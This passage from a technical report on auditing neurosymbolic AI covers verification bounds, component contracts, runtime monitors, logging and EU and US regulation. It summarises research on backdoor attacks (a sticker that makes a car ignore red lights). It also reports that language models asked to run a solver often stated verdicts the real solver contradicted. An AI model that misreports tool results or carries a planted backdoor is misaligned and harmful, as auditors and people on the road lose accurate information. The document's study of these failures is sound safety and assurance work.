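In this example, it was easy to see which end of each range to use. In larger rule sets, whether a symbol raises or lowers p can depend on the other symbols. The extremes of p still lie at the ends of the ranges, but in the worst case the verifier has to try all 2^n combinations of ends for n symbols. For each combination, it has to add up the probabilities of all the situations that satisfy the rules, and that sum can have exponentially many terms. Manginas and colleagues show that the exact problem is NP^#P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any NP search (here, over combinations of ends) in which checking a candidate may require solving a #P counting problem (here, computing the sum).

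### Compiling rules into arithmetic

Engineers can do the counting in advance by compiling the rules into an arithmetic circuit, as DeepProbLog does. "And" becomes multiplication, "or" becomes addition, and "not" becomes subtraction from 1. The compiler first has to rewrite the rules so that these operations give correct probabilities. In the running example, the red light has probability 0.9 and the pedestrian 0.2, so adding them would give 1.1 for "red light or pedestrian" instead of the correct 0.92. The compiler therefore rewrites the condition as "red light, or no red light and a pedestrian", whose two parts can't both be true.

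Compiling can be very slow, but engineers do it only once per rule set. Even after compiling, finding the exact range for each image is NP-hard, so Manginas and colleagues compute approximate bounds instead. They attach the circuit to the end of the networks, which makes the whole system a single calculation, and use an existing verifier to propagate bounds through it.

The bounds can be loose for the same reason as in the two-unit network. The circuit for the driving rule treats "accelerate" as a separate input, a:

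$$p = b + a(1-r)(1-c)$$

The car accelerates exactly when it doesn't brake, so a is 1 − b and lies in [0.1, 0.4]. If the verifier treats a and b as independent, it gets

$$0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.648 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 1.152$$

The range [0.648, 1.152] is valid because it contains every possible value of p. Its upper end is an impossible probability because the method combines a 0.9 chance of braking with a 0.4 chance of accelerating. The lower end is still enough to prove that p stays above 0.5. If the requirement were that p stay above 0.7, this method would return "unknown" for an image that the exact calculation passes.

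### Digits and dashcam frames

Manginas and colleagues first tested the method on sums of handwritten digits, with a network that reads 98% of single digits correctly. They compared it with a slower method that uses the same loose bounds in the network but calculates the exact range through the rules. For changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, both methods proved that 90.6% of sums of two digits were stable. For sums of five digits, the slower method proved 78.3% stable and the faster one 76.7%, so the looser treatment of the rules made little difference.

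The faster method saved a great deal of time. With changes of up to 0.01 and five or more digits, the slower method didn't finish a single sum in 72 hours. Marabou, an exact network verifier, couldn't process the whole system because it didn't support some of the system's operations. Verifying the digit network alone took Marabou an average of 314 seconds per image.

The driving experiment used the braking rule and 3,143 dashcam frames that comply with it. The two six-layer networks were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate. The fast method took about 0.09 seconds per frame.

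| Largest change to each pixel value | Test frames proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

These changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is about 0.004, so the method proved nothing even for a quarter of a step. The car might still follow the rule after such a change, and the bounds may be too loose to prove it. Most of the looseness came from the networks. Treating the rules exactly gave nearly the same results, so a better solver for the rules wouldn't have helped. Manginas and colleagues expect that training the networks to be easier to verify would allow proofs that cover much larger changes.

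A proof that a frame is robust is a proof about p, which measures whether the two networks' outputs agree with the rule. The red light and the car ahead are both symbols that one of the networks outputs. Suppose the light is red, but the detector gives a red light and a car ahead a probability of 0.02 each, and the other network gives braking 0.1. Then p is about 0.96, and a verifier could prove that the frame is robust even though the car drives through the red light.

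### When guarantees on parts combine

Since nobody can verify a whole car in one go, both research agendas on the subject recommend assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers write a contract for each component, which states what the component may assume and what it then guarantees. A braking system in three parts might have these:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Concept extractor | Daylight, clean lens | Gives a pedestrian a value of at least 0.8 from 50 metres away |
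| Rule layer | A pedestrian has a value of at least 0.5 | Outputs "stop" |
| Brakes | Dry road, at most 50 km/h, "stop" at least 30 metres before the crossing | The car halts before the crossing |

The contracts combine if each component guarantees what the next one assumes. Here they do, because 0.8 is more than 0.5 and a "stop" at about 50 metres is early enough for the brakes. Together, the contracts guarantee that the car halts for pedestrians in daylight, on a dry road, at up to 50 km/h and with a clean lens, but they don't cover rain or darkness.

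Now suppose the extractor guarantees the value of 0.8 only from 25 metres. All three contracts can still be true, and the car can still hit somebody, because the brakes need 30 metres to stop it. Mismatches like this are easy to miss when different teams write the contracts. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want the description of the boundary between network and rules to include units, coordinate systems, how long a symbol stays valid, how uncertain it is, and what the network outputs when it doesn't know. They stress that writing a contract doesn't establish that the component meets it.

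The extractor's contract is the hard one to establish. A proof of local robustness isn't enough, because it shows that the pedestrian value stays high near one tested image, whereas the rule layer assumes that it is high for every pedestrian. What the auditor can usually get is a measured failure rate. Suppose tests show that the extractor fails at no more than 0.1% of crossings with a pedestrian and the brakes at no more than 0.01%, and a proof shows that the rule layer never fails. Then the system fails at no more than

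$$0.1\% + 0 + 0.01\% = 0.11\%$$

of those crossings. This sum is valid even if the failures tend to happen together. But both rates must count the same thing under the same conditions. An error rate per video frame can't be added to a failure rate per crossing, and a rate from dry summer roads doesn't carry over to November.

The assumptions can also stop being true while the car is moving, for example when fog comes down. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues suggest running a monitor that checks the assumptions and switches control to a simpler, verified controller when one of them fails. In the example, that controller could slow the car until it can stop within the distance at which the extractor still works. The auditor would then need evidence that the monitor detects fog, another property that nobody can define in pixels.

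## Weighing auditability against accuracy, coverage and cost

Engineers can prove that a separate rule layer meets its contract, which they can rarely do for a concept extractor. But adding such a layer can lower a system's accuracy, leave questions unanswered, and take a lot of computing time or human labour. The size of these drawbacks depends heavily on the task.

### One system for each design

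Chen built a system of each type and compared them. His embedded system is a network of logic gates. Each unit has two inputs, a and b, and ends up as one of the 16 possible gates, such as "and" or "or". A gate's output jumps between 0 and 1, which gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. During training, each unit therefore computes

$$c = \sigma(w_1 a + w_2 b + w_3 ab + w_4)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After training, the program calculates c for the four possible pairs of inputs and rounds each result. Suppose a unit has learned the weights 10, 10, −10 and −5. It outputs about 0.007 when both inputs are 0 and about 0.993 for the other three pairs. These round to 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the unit becomes an "or" gate. Training chooses only the gates, because the wiring between them is random and fixed.

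On a set of 286 breast cancer records, a network of 640 logic gates was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a small ordinary network. On a much larger set of census records, the gate network scored 84.8% and the ordinary network 84.9%. Using gates therefore sacrificed almost no accuracy on these tasks, but nobody can follow the reasoning through 640 of them.

A solver can still check a logic gate network that a person can't read, because gates translate directly into a logical formula. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, trained networks of 150 to 900 gates on records about people. They used a solver to find the confidence level above which changing only a person's gender or ethnicity can never reverse a decision. The solver finished for every network on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, which contained German credit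 records, nearly all the larger networks exceeded the eight-hour limit. An embedded design can therefore be verified even when it isn't readable, at least for records with no more than 16 features.

Chen's separate system, LLM-SS, answers yes/no questions such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. It has three stages:

1. Llama2-7B, a small language model from 2023, writes premises in English, either as plain facts or as "if" sentences.
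2. Another language model translates the premises into the language of a solver called Clingo, while a program blocks any output that would break the language's grammar.
3. Clingo derives the answer.

On StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer, LLM-SS answered 54.5% correctly. Llama2-7B got 60.6% by writing out its reasoning, and random guessing would get about 50%. Without the grammar check, 17.8% of the questions got no answer and LLM-SS's accuracy fell to 48.5%. A larger model might not be enough to close the gap, since an earlier system of the same type scored only 54.0% with GPT-4.

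Chen blames the six-point gap on the translation stage. For example, if one premise gives a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", Clingo can't compare them. Translation problems probably explain most of the gap. But a language model that writes out its reasoning can also give the right answer when its stated premises don't support it, which Chen himself lists as a flaw. LLM-SS can't do this, so part of the gap may exist because its answers must follow from its premises.

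He concludes that the separate design is more promising for general reasoning. The solver's steps stay readable, and the system keeps the language model's knowledge. A network of gates becomes unreadable as it grows and starts without that knowledge.

The evidence for this is thin. The two systems took different tests, so their scores can't be compared directly. Chen replies that gate networks can't yet process language, and that he is mainly comparing readability and general abilities. He also defends using one system per design, arguing that each has the defining features of its class. That argument is weaker for the embedded design, which includes language models that learned rules in training and kept all their other knowledge. A small model from 2023 that scored close to chance is also weak evidence about current models.

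### Premises from an opaque source

Chen's conclusion also requires accepting that nobody can see how the language model selected its premises or translated them. He thinks this is acceptable because we call a person's argument logical without asking how their memory works.

A practical argument supports his view. An auditor can look up the premise "Leonardo da Vinci died in 1519" in the same way whether a model, a person or a database supplied it. If all the premises are true and the translation is right, the solver's conclusion must be true.

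Chen's argument is weaker when premises are missing or hard to check. A model could write down only the true premises that favour one answer and leave out an exception, and each premise would still pass. An auditor can't check "The crossing is empty" in an encyclopedia and needs the recorded image. A regulator who has to approve the system in advance can't check premises that the model hasn't written yet. Chen's argument is reasonable for reviewing a single answer based on public facts, as long as somebody also looks for missing premises, but it is a much weaker reason to approve a system.

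### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Missing premises are common in law. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues gave language models clauses from real confidentiality agreements. For each clause and claim, the system had to decide whether the clause guarantees the claim, rules it out, or does neither.

One clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The claim that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, though many readers would accept the claim anyway. Applying a strict standard, the researchers labelled such cases "neither" and changed 71 labels in an existing dataset from "guaranteed" to "neither".

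Each model answered directly and also translated the clause and the claim into logic. Either the same model or the Z3 solver then judged the translation.

| Model | Direct answer correct | Model judges the logic | Solver judges the logic | No usable solver code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
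| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

All five models scored higher than the solver when judging the logic. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models supplying unstated assumptions, whereas the solver answers "neither" if an assumption is missing. Faulty code also explains much of the difference. If the cases without usable code are left out, the solver's score with DeepSeek's translations rises from 45.3% to about 59%, which closes most of the gap.

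The scores also don't show which kinds of mistakes each method made, which matters in an audit. The most dangerous mistake here is reporting a guarantee that the contract doesn't contain. The models did this in 12% to 30% of all cases when they answered directly, compared with 1% to 13% for the solver. But the solver missed more of the guarantees that do exist.

The higher scores in the third column have another weakness. The researchers told the models to run the solver and report its verdict, but the models often gave a verdict that the real solver contradicted, at rates ranging from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. An auditor should therefore take the verdict from the solver's own log.

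Contracts rely on background knowledge, so a strict answer isn't always what a client needs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solver could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn "neither" into a definite answer. A lawyer would then decide whether to accept them. In the example, the lawyer would only need to check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

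### When no answer is cheaper than a wrong one

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. Solver-based systems often have lower coverage because some translations don't run. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) estimates the cost of this trade-off using 100 invented US tax cases. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct tax to the dollar.

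They charged $270 for each unanswered case, the average cost of filing a US tax return. If the system overstated the tax, the cost was the excess. If it understated the tax by more than $5,000 and more than 10%, the cost was a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 calculates the tax | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
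| GPT-5 translates the law and the facts into Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 translates only the facts, and people have translated the law | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

Translating everything into Prolog gave fewer right answers than direct calculation but cost less, because a wrong answer can cost thousands of dollars. The $299 estimate is rough, plus or minus $288, because a few large mistakes account for most of it.

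The last method gave the most correct answers at the lowest cost, but it needed far more preparation. People had edited nine sections of the tax code to remove ambiguities and then translated them by hand. GPT-5 was also given five similar cases with correct translations, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

### Explanations and resistance to attack

A separate component can also make it easier to find out which parts of the input mattered. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the system's answer, whatever the other pixels show. To find one, a solver first identifies which symbols are enough to guarantee the answer. For example, the first digit of each number is enough to show that the binary number 000 is not greater than 101. A network verifier then finds the pixels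 that fix the network's reading of those two digits.

One of the six tasks Paul and colleagues used is a Pac-Man puzzle, where the system must find the length of the shortest path that avoids the ghosts. The explanations averaged 1,617 of the image's 10,000 pixels and took about eight minutes each. The networks that did the tasks without a solver were too large for this method, so the researchers explained them with SHAP, which estimates each pixel's influence but offers no guarantees. On the puzzle, the SHAP explanations averaged 7,038 pixels and took about five minutes each.

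Across all six tasks, the explanations covered about 16% of the pixels with the separate design and 60% without it. The separate systems were also more accurate on every task. But the two percentages come from different explanation methods, so the difference may not be due to the design alone. Size alone is also a poor measure, because SHAP explanations of the whole separate system covered only 7% of the pixels, but those pixels were scattered over the image and made no sense. The two-step method needs images that come in separate pieces, such as the squares of a grid, so it doesn't suit street scenes.

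Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. They tested similar image networks with and without Scallop, a rule language that engineers can train together with a network. They also attacked each system by slightly altering its input images. The last two columns show the share of accuracy lost to the attacks.

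| Task | Accuracy with rules | Accuracy without | Lost to attack with rules | Lost to attack without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two handwritten digits | 98.6% | 98.4% | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Add five handwritten digits | 96.3% | 28.3% | 10.4% | 99.1% |
| Classify photographs (CIFAR-10) | 71.3% | 77.2% | 94.3% | 97.2% |
| Decide whether a line connects two dots | 73.4% | 72.6% | 99.0% | 71.3% |

The rules of addition are exactly right, and a network without them has to see enough examples of every possible sum to learn them. For the photographs, the researchers had to invent rules that described ten classes with 11 features. In these rules, a cat differs from a dog only by having retractable claws. Those are rarely visible in a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, so it isn't surprising that the rules reduced accuracy.

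In the dot task, the separate system learned a reasoning shortcut. It switched a single dot symbol on or off to signal its answer, regardless of where the real dots were. The researchers discovered this by plotting the symbols, which would have been harder with an ordinary network. But this system was also easier to attack, so being able to inspect it didn't make it more robust.

An attacker can also tamper with the training data, as in the example of the yellow sticker that makes the car ignore red lights. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepProbLog with ordinary networks under such attacks. DeepProbLog was more robust on average, but the protection depended on whether the rules excluded the output the attacker wanted.

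Suppose a system adds a photographed digit to a digit that the user types. If the user types 7, no misreading of the photograph can make the total 3, but an attacker who wants a total of 12 only has to make the network read the photograph as a 5. The sticker attack is like the second case, because the rule lets the car proceed if the extractor fails to report the red light. Corallo and colleagues also found that the rules gave little protection against an attacker who would accept any wrong answer.

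### The cost of computing and of writing rules

Exact inference means adding up the probabilities of all the symbol combinations that lead to each answer. Two photographed digits have 100 combinations, five have 100,000, and 15 have a million billion. When the rule is addition, a program can use its structure to avoid listing them all, but no known method is fast for every rule set. Engineers therefore often use approximations, and what an auditor can rely on depends on which one they choose.

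Some methods compute upper and lower bounds on a probability and stop once these are close enough. In the running example, the most probable combination is a red light without a pedestrian, at 0.72. The other combinations add up to 0.28, so the probability of "stop" must be between 0.72 and 1. If the car stops whenever this probability exceeds 0.5, the program can skip the rest of the calculation and still make the same decision as the full calculation would.

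Another method trains a network to imitate the inference. This can be much faster, but if the network makes the decisions at run time, the rules are again only in the weights. A third method uses approximate inference during training and an exact solver afterwards. Marra and colleagues cite protein design as an example of approximate training with thousands of interacting amino acids. They reject the general claim that neurosymbolic systems can't scale. An auditor needs to know which approximation, if any, the deployed system uses.

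Scallop limits computation by keeping only the k most probable derivations of each answer. The results in the table above are for k = 3. Richards and colleagues found that lowering k to 1 after training made almost no difference on most tasks, so less computation can sometimes be good enough.

Human labour is often harder to reduce. Chen considers it infeasible to write rules by hand for hundreds of broad subjects. Language models can translate text into rules, but people then have to check the translations. This effort is easiest to justify when many decisions share the same rules. A translated tax code can be used for millions of returns, whereas the clauses of a contract may apply to only two companies.

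### Does readability have to cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and readability where none exists. Her argument is strongest for data whose columns have a meaning, such as age or previous convictions. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends building readable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

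Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published the essay *The Bitter Lesson* the same year. He argued that building human knowledge into AI systems tends to help at first and then hold back progress. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that could use more computing power eventually performed better.

Each view fits some of the evidence. On Chen's census records, an ordinary network had no real advantage over his network of logic gates, but the gate network was too large to count as readable. On the photographs, the hand-written features limited the system's performance.

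In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025), He and Wang tested GPT-4o and the smaller language model CodeLlama-13B with and without a solver. For each task, the table shows GPT-4o's best result with a solver.

| Task | With a solver | Written reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (deduce who lives in which house from clues) | 71.7% | 28.2% |
| School arithmetic with very large numbers | 78.0% | 69.1% |
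| School arithmetic in reverse (find a missing number from the answer) | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Deciding whether a statement follows from everyday facts | 27.4% | 81.8% |

The solver helps when a problem states all its rules and needs a long search or exact calculation. Written reasoning is better when there are few steps and they depend on what words mean. GPT-4o is now an old model, so this pattern is more useful than the scores. Prompting also explains part of the differences. Without a worked example, the solver's best score on the puzzles was only 38.1%, and the solver had no worked example for the everyday facts.

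Sutton's argument applies more to hand-written rules than to solvers, because he names search as one of the methods that benefit from more computing power. It also applies less to requirements than to rules for recognizing things. A network may well learn a better way to recognize cats than "cats have retractable claws", but a car has to stop at a red light even if another policy would make traffic flow faster. Somebody has to write that requirement down for the audit anyway, so using it at run time takes less extra work than Sutton's argument suggests.

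### Choices open to a designer

A designer can use written rules to make the decision when the rules are complete and the facts are easy to verify, as with a tax calculation. When nobody can state the rules, as in recognizing a cat, an ordinary network is the better choice, and the auditor must rely mainly on testing and inspection. Many products need both, such as a network to read a receipt and written rules to calculate the tax.

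Another option, used in run-time shields, is to let a network propose an answer and have a separate program check it. Checking an answer often takes much less computation than finding one. For example, a program can check a completed Zebra puzzle by going through the clues once, without searching. The network can use everything it has learned, and the checker rejects any output that breaks a written rule.

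Like any shield, the checker can miss a red light if it uses the same extractor as the rest of the car. A second sensor or an independently trained network would reduce that risk, but would add cost and could also be wrong.

A designer can also have the system work out an answer in two ways and accept it only if the results agree. Jurayj and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1. When the model's own calculation had to match the result from Prolog and the hand-translated law, the system gave 47 right answers and no wrong ones, and left 53 cases unanswered. With only 47 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. Comparing two Prolog runs instead gave 81 right answers and five wrong ones. This cost an average of $40 per case instead of $143, because far fewer cases went to a person.

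The stricter check would be worth using if mistakes were more serious than they are in these tax cases. Its value also depends on whether someone can take over when it rejects an answer. A tax system can pass a difficult case to an accountant, but a driverless car must act within a second or so. Replacing a rejected "proceed" with "stop" is sensible at a crossing but may be dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, so the designer needs rules for the fallback as well.

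## Recording decisions and repeating the audit after changes

Whichever design the engineers choose, someone may have to explain one of the car's decisions, perhaps months and several software updates later. They can do this only if the car saved the right data when it made the decision.

### What to save

In the embedded design, the record must include at least the input, the version of the weights and the output. If the network also uses earlier video frames, the record must include those too. An investigator can then load the old weights, run the recorded input through them and confirm that the output is the same, apart from small rounding differences. Replaying a decision confirms that the record matches the network, but to explain the decision, the investigator still has to inspect the network, for example by swapping activations between images.

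For the separate design, the record needs the same entries for the concept extractor, plus the symbol values, the rule file's version and the solver's steps, with a certificate if the derivation is long. If a language model translated text into logic, the record also needs both the text and the logic, because a second run may translate the text differently.

Version numbers aren't reliable if someone can edit a file without changing its number. A hash, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents, is safer because in practice any edit changes it.

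*Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) proposes a useful format for robots, in which facts are recorded with a source and a confidence. In its example of a robot that fastens screws, the robot's camera model identifies a screw's thread size as M3 with a confidence of 0.70, and the design file lists the hole's thread size as M3 with a confidence of 1.00.

A record of a car braking at a red light could label each entry as exact, measured, or inferred. An exact entry is one that a program copied or calculated and that another program can reproduce. A measured entry comes from an instrument or a test sample and has a margin of error. An inferred entry is a conclusion that could be wrong even if all the other entries are right.

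| Entry | Sample content | Separate design | Embedded design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Image file | Exact | Exact |
| Speed | 38 km/h | Measured | Measured |
| Network version | Hash of the weights | Exact | Exact |
| Symbol values | Red light 0.9, pedestrian 0.2 | Exact | Exact, if the network outputs symbols |
| Situation on the street | Red light, no pedestrian | Inferred | Inferred |
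| Failure rate at red lights in earlier tests | Below 0.1% | Measured | Measured |
| Rule version | Hash of the rule file | Exact | None |
| Calculation | 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92 | Exact | None |
| Decision | Stop | Exact | Exact |
| Reason for the decision | Red light | Exact, given the symbols | Inferred |
| Deceleration | 3.5 m/s² | Measured | Measured |

If the car stops whenever the calculated probability is above 0.5, an investigator can use arithmetic to check why it stopped in the separate design. Setting the red light to 0 lowers the result to 0.2, so the car would have driven on. Setting the pedestrian to 0 leaves the result at 0.9. In the embedded design, the investigator has to infer the reason from experiments on the network.

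"Exact" describes the record and not the street, so the pedestrian value can be exact and still wrong.

The image takes up by far the most space. At ten decisions a second, uncompressed images of one million pixels fill about 108 gigabytes an hour, while the values of three symbols fill less than half a megabyte. If engineers keep only the symbols, nobody can check them against the street. Saving images only when the extractor reports a hazard would leave out any pedestrians it missed. It is better to store the last minute of video continuously, have an impact sensor lock it after a collision, and save a random sample of ordinary images as well.

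### Explanations that cover both parts

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* applies the same idea to drug factories. When a raw material turns out to be contaminated, staff must follow a set procedure: classify the severity, contain the problem, find the cause, and approve and carry out a correction. In the proposed design, a written process model determines the next step, and a language model carries it out. For the first step, the language model reads the documents and classifies the severity as "minor", "major" or "critical". A program checks that the output is one of these three and that a critical case triggers the mandatory report to the regulator. If the check fails, the program prompts the language model again with a description of the violation.

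An explanation of the outcome then combines evidence that differs in reliability. The process model's log is faithful by construction, because that model chose the step. The language model's reasons for answering "minor" are a reconstruction and may not match what produced the answer. The agenda therefore calls for audit documents that mark which parts the system's structure guarantees to be faithful and which are only a best effort.

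A wrong classification passes the check if its format is right, so even a fully labelled explanation doesn't show that "minor" was the right answer. According to the agenda, the most useful conditions, such as whether a correction addresses the root cause, are hard to verify formally, and whether the whole design is feasible remains a question for future work.

Research on such explanations is fairly scarce. The agenda cites a review of 167 neurosymbolic publications from 2020 to 2024, of which only 28% addressed explainability, while 63% addressed learning and inference. These percentages measure what the publications studied, not how many of the systems can explain a decision.

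### After somebody edits a rule

Suppose engineers adapt the car's software for an ambulance by adding the emergency exception for red lights, with an emergency symbol that the crew sets with a switch. The auditor can ask a solver for every situation in which the old and new rules give different decisions:

$$(P \lor R) \oplus \big(P \lor (R \land \neg E)\big) \;\equiv\; \neg P \land R \land E$$

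P stands for a pedestrian, R for a red light and E for an emergency, and ⊕ means that exactly one side is true. The decisions differ only in an emergency with a red light and no pedestrian. A lawyer can review that situation, and the auditor can rerun the checks for contradictions and required properties. Because the solver compares the complete rule files, it also finds any side effects on unedited rules.

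The comparison doesn't cover the meaning of the symbols. Confusing pedestrians with red lights didn't affect decisions under the old rule but is dangerous under the new one. The auditor therefore has to measure how well the extractor tells them apart, even though the engineers haven't changed the extractor.

### After retraining

Retraining adjusts weights that many decisions share, so an auditor can't tell by inspecting the weights which decisions will change. The accuracy score can stay the same even when many do. Suppose the old and new networks each make 100 mistakes on the same 10,000 images. If no image is in both sets of mistakes, the new network fails on 100 images that the old one handled correctly, and all of them could show pedestrians at night. Running both networks on the same images and examining every difference is more informative than comparing their scores.

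The requirements and labelled images from the earlier audit are still valid, so rerunning the tests can take little work. But extracted rules, circuit studies and formal proofs describe the old weights, so the auditor has to redo them for the new ones. The tests also need some fresh images, since engineers may have tuned the new network to the old set, even unintentionally.

The separate design only partly avoids this. Suppose the engineers retrain the concept extractor and leave the rule file alone. For the image in the sample record, the red-light value falls from 0.9 to 0.3, while the pedestrian value stays at 0.2. The probability of "stop" is now

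$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.44$$

and the car drives through the red light. The rule file has the same hash as before, and every certificate about it is still valid. An approval should therefore name the rule file and the extractor version together, and lapse when either changes.

Recording the source of each fact helps show which rules retraining can affect. The screw-fastening robot checks that the screw fits the hole. The screw's thread size comes from the camera model, so retraining that model could make the robot accept the wrong screw. The maximum torque, 0.6 newton metres, comes from a table that the robot looks up using the design file. Retraining can't change that limit as long as the robot still identifies the right hole.

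Wickramarachchi and colleagues propose separate updates for perception and for the written knowledge. Experts would review changes to the knowledge, such as lowering the torque limit to 0.55 after repeated faults, but the proposal doesn't include a similar review for perception updates. Given the red-light example, perception updates need review at least as much. The proposal reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often retraining changes the effect of an untouched rule.

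### EU rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act sets requirements on logging, transparency and human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that decides whether a person is creditworthy. As of December 2026, these requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. They mostly won't apply directly to the car in the running example, because the EU regulates motor vehicles mainly through separate legislation.

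*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents for the records only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. It doesn't specifically require any system to log symbol values or rule versions.

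Organizations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 26*. DATUREX's copy of *Art. 19 AI Act* gives the same minimum for providers, the companies that supply the systems. Six months may be too short for a fault that takes years to reach a court, as Robodebt did.

Technical logs can also miss human mistakes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and model versions isn't enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. A good record therefore includes who reviewed the output and whether they changed it.

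Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions for use must state its accuracy and known risks, but must describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limitations, override it and stop it safely.

None of these articles prescribes a design, but some of their requirements are easier to meet with one than with the other.

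| Requirement | Separate design | Embedded design |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | Easy, and the logs can include the rule applied | Easy, but the logs explain less |
| Output that users can interpret | Easier, if the symbols are reliable | Usually needs extra explanation tools |
| Stated accuracy | Needs tests of the whole system | Needs tests of the whole system |
| Override and safe stop | Depends on the controls around the system | Depends on the controls around the system |

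The embedded design may still be the easier way to achieve high accuracy when nobody can write good rules for the task. Readable output can also encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which *Article 14* requires overseers to stay aware of. "Stop: red light" may look more convincing than the number 0.92 alone, even if the system mistook a shop sign for a red light.

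Under the European Union's amended rules, the data quality criteria for systems with no trained parts cover only the testing data. A system that keeps its rules in a separate component but uses a trained extractor doesn't qualify for this exemption. The amendment also sets separate competence codes for outside assessors in symbolic AI and in machine learning that processes images. A system that uses both would presumably need assessors qualified in both.

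Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Recital 128 defines this as a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change of purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined and assessed in advance don't count as substantial. A one-line rule edit could therefore require a new assessment even though learning that was assessed in advance doesn't. An auditor still has reason to repeat the tests in both cases, because the network's behaviour can change even when the law doesn't count the change as substantial.

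Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether retraining alone counts as a significant design change is debatable.

### Guidance for US banks

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, describes sound practice as validating a model (generally before its first use), comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring and documenting it. How often a bank revalidates a model depends partly on how much the model changes. The guidance also recommends review by independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed, influence that the lawyers who objected to Robodebt lacked.

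The guidance is not binding and doesn't prescribe a design. Readable rules make it easier to assess whether a model's reasoning is sound, but a bank can also use a network with rules learned inside it, because the guidance allows interpretability measures or comparison with other models when a model's theory is hard to evaluate.

Its definition of a model may leave out parts of a system that keeps its rules in a separate component. The definition covers complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories, but excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind it. An ordinary network that scores loan applications is therefore a model, while written rules that act on its score may not be. An income-averaging rule like Robodebt's could fall outside the definition too. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries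 out tasks with some autonomy. If a language model translates a bank's lending policy into logic and a solver applies it, the guidance may therefore cover neither part.

The Federal Reserve leaves banks to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The OCC, one of the other two agencies, announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.
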